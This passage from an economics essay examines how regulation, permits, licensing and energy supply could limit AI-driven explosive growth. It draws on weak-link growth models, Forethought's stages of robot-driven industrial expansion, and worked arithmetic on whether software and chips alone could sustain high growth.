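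They run each case with and without a 3 percent share of tasks that machines can never do. In the slow case, this makes no visible difference for 75 years because so many other tasks still need people. In the fast case, it determines whether growth explodes or eventually falls back towards the rate at which people improve. A permanent legal ban on automating a few essential tasks could therefore look harmless for decades and later become the main limit on growth. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that growth speeds up greatly only once AI has removed the vast majority of weak links.

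Critics think these models leave out what is special about AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that new ideas in the model improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would aim research at the bottlenecks. The model also leaves out self-improving AI and digital workers whose number can grow with investment. Coey admits that suggesting such additions is much easier than modeling them. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects automation to come earlier than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

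Models that include more of this give faster growth. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes one from the research organisation Epoch AI in which growth surges more easily than its builders expected. The paper contrasts forecasts of more than 30 percent growth a year with the economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast that AI will add less than 2 percent to American output over a decade. A gap this large between careful forecasters comes mostly from their assumptions, and none of these models includes an estimate of how much work the law will reserve for people.

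Output is also a poor measure of the harm done by slow regulation. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's benefits to health could matter more to people than its effect on growth. A pill that gave old people ten more healthy years might add little to national output, but delaying it by five years would still be a great loss.

### Robots that build robots

Explosive growth would eventually require machines to do physical work too. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots run factories that build more robots. Finally, very small machines do the building, and their number might double within days or weeks.

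The first stage needs no new hardware. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI tells them how to do the job better. Forethought estimates that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as well run, and that office workers who lost their jobs would double the manual workforce. Together these would give a roughly tenfold gain.

Regulation is mentioned here only briefly, as one of several human factors that could slow the change, but this stage looks quite exposed to it. A German works council could refuse to let an employer monitor staff with cameras. Many American states license electricians and plumbers, so a former accountant couldn't simply take up either trade. Without the extra workers, the gain would be about sixfold.

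In the second stage, the speed depends on how long the robots and their factories take to double in number. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half as much as their buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Forethought expects constant operation and better management by AI to cut this to about one year, although its appendix also gives a more cautious figure of a few years. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

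Few rules stop a company from using robots in its own factory, but it needs permission to build the factory and the power supply. If permits added two years to each one-year doubling, the number of robots would double every three years. That is growth of 26 percent a year instead of 100 percent, and a tenfold increase would take ten years instead of a little over three. Companies could reduce the delay by applying for many permits in advance or by building where permits are quick. A two-year delay would make permits a much larger obstacle than Forethought's brief mention suggests, though mainly in countries that are slow to grant them.

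### Could software and chips carry growth alone?

Suppose every heavily regulated sector stayed as it is, and all the growth came from software, chips and other industries that can expand without much permission. The growth of the whole economy is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by their size. If these industries make up 3 percent of output and double every year, while the rest grows by 3 percent, the contribution is small at first:

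0.03 × 100% + 0.97 × 3% ≈ 6%

Total growth reaches 30 percent only when the fast industries make up 28 percent of output, which takes just under four years. If they grew by 50 percent a year instead, total growth would take ten years to reach 30 percent, and they would by then be more than half of the economy. If they grew by 30 percent a year, total growth would approach 30 percent but never reach it.

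The calculation assumes that prices stay the same. Clancy objects that when an industry improves very quickly, its products become cheap, and the industry shrinks as a share of the economy unless people want vastly more of those products. A desktop computer today, for example, has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet computing is still a small part of American output and US growth has stayed near 2 percent. Baumol's argument works in reverse here, since the money people save on computing goes to housing, health care and other things that haven't become cheaper.

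AI could escape this pattern for longer than earlier software did, because it can do work that companies now pay people to do, and that market is many times larger than the market for software. But the largest gains would come from hospitals, building sites and other places where licences and permits matter, so the AI industry could not take over most of the economy and stay lightly regulated.

Chips also need electricity, which comes from a regulated sector. Data centres used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. In the example of yearly doubling, the fast industries would be about 14 times their present size when total growth reached 30 percent. If data centres grew at the same rate and became no more efficient, they would need about a fifth of the electricity the world now produces. More efficient chips would reduce that, and data centres can generate some of their own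 power, but someone would still need permission to build many power plants. Software and chips could plausibly add several percentage points a year to growth for a while. Sustained growth of 30 percent would probably also require faster building and cheaper energy, two of the areas where Dourado found the rules most obstructive.
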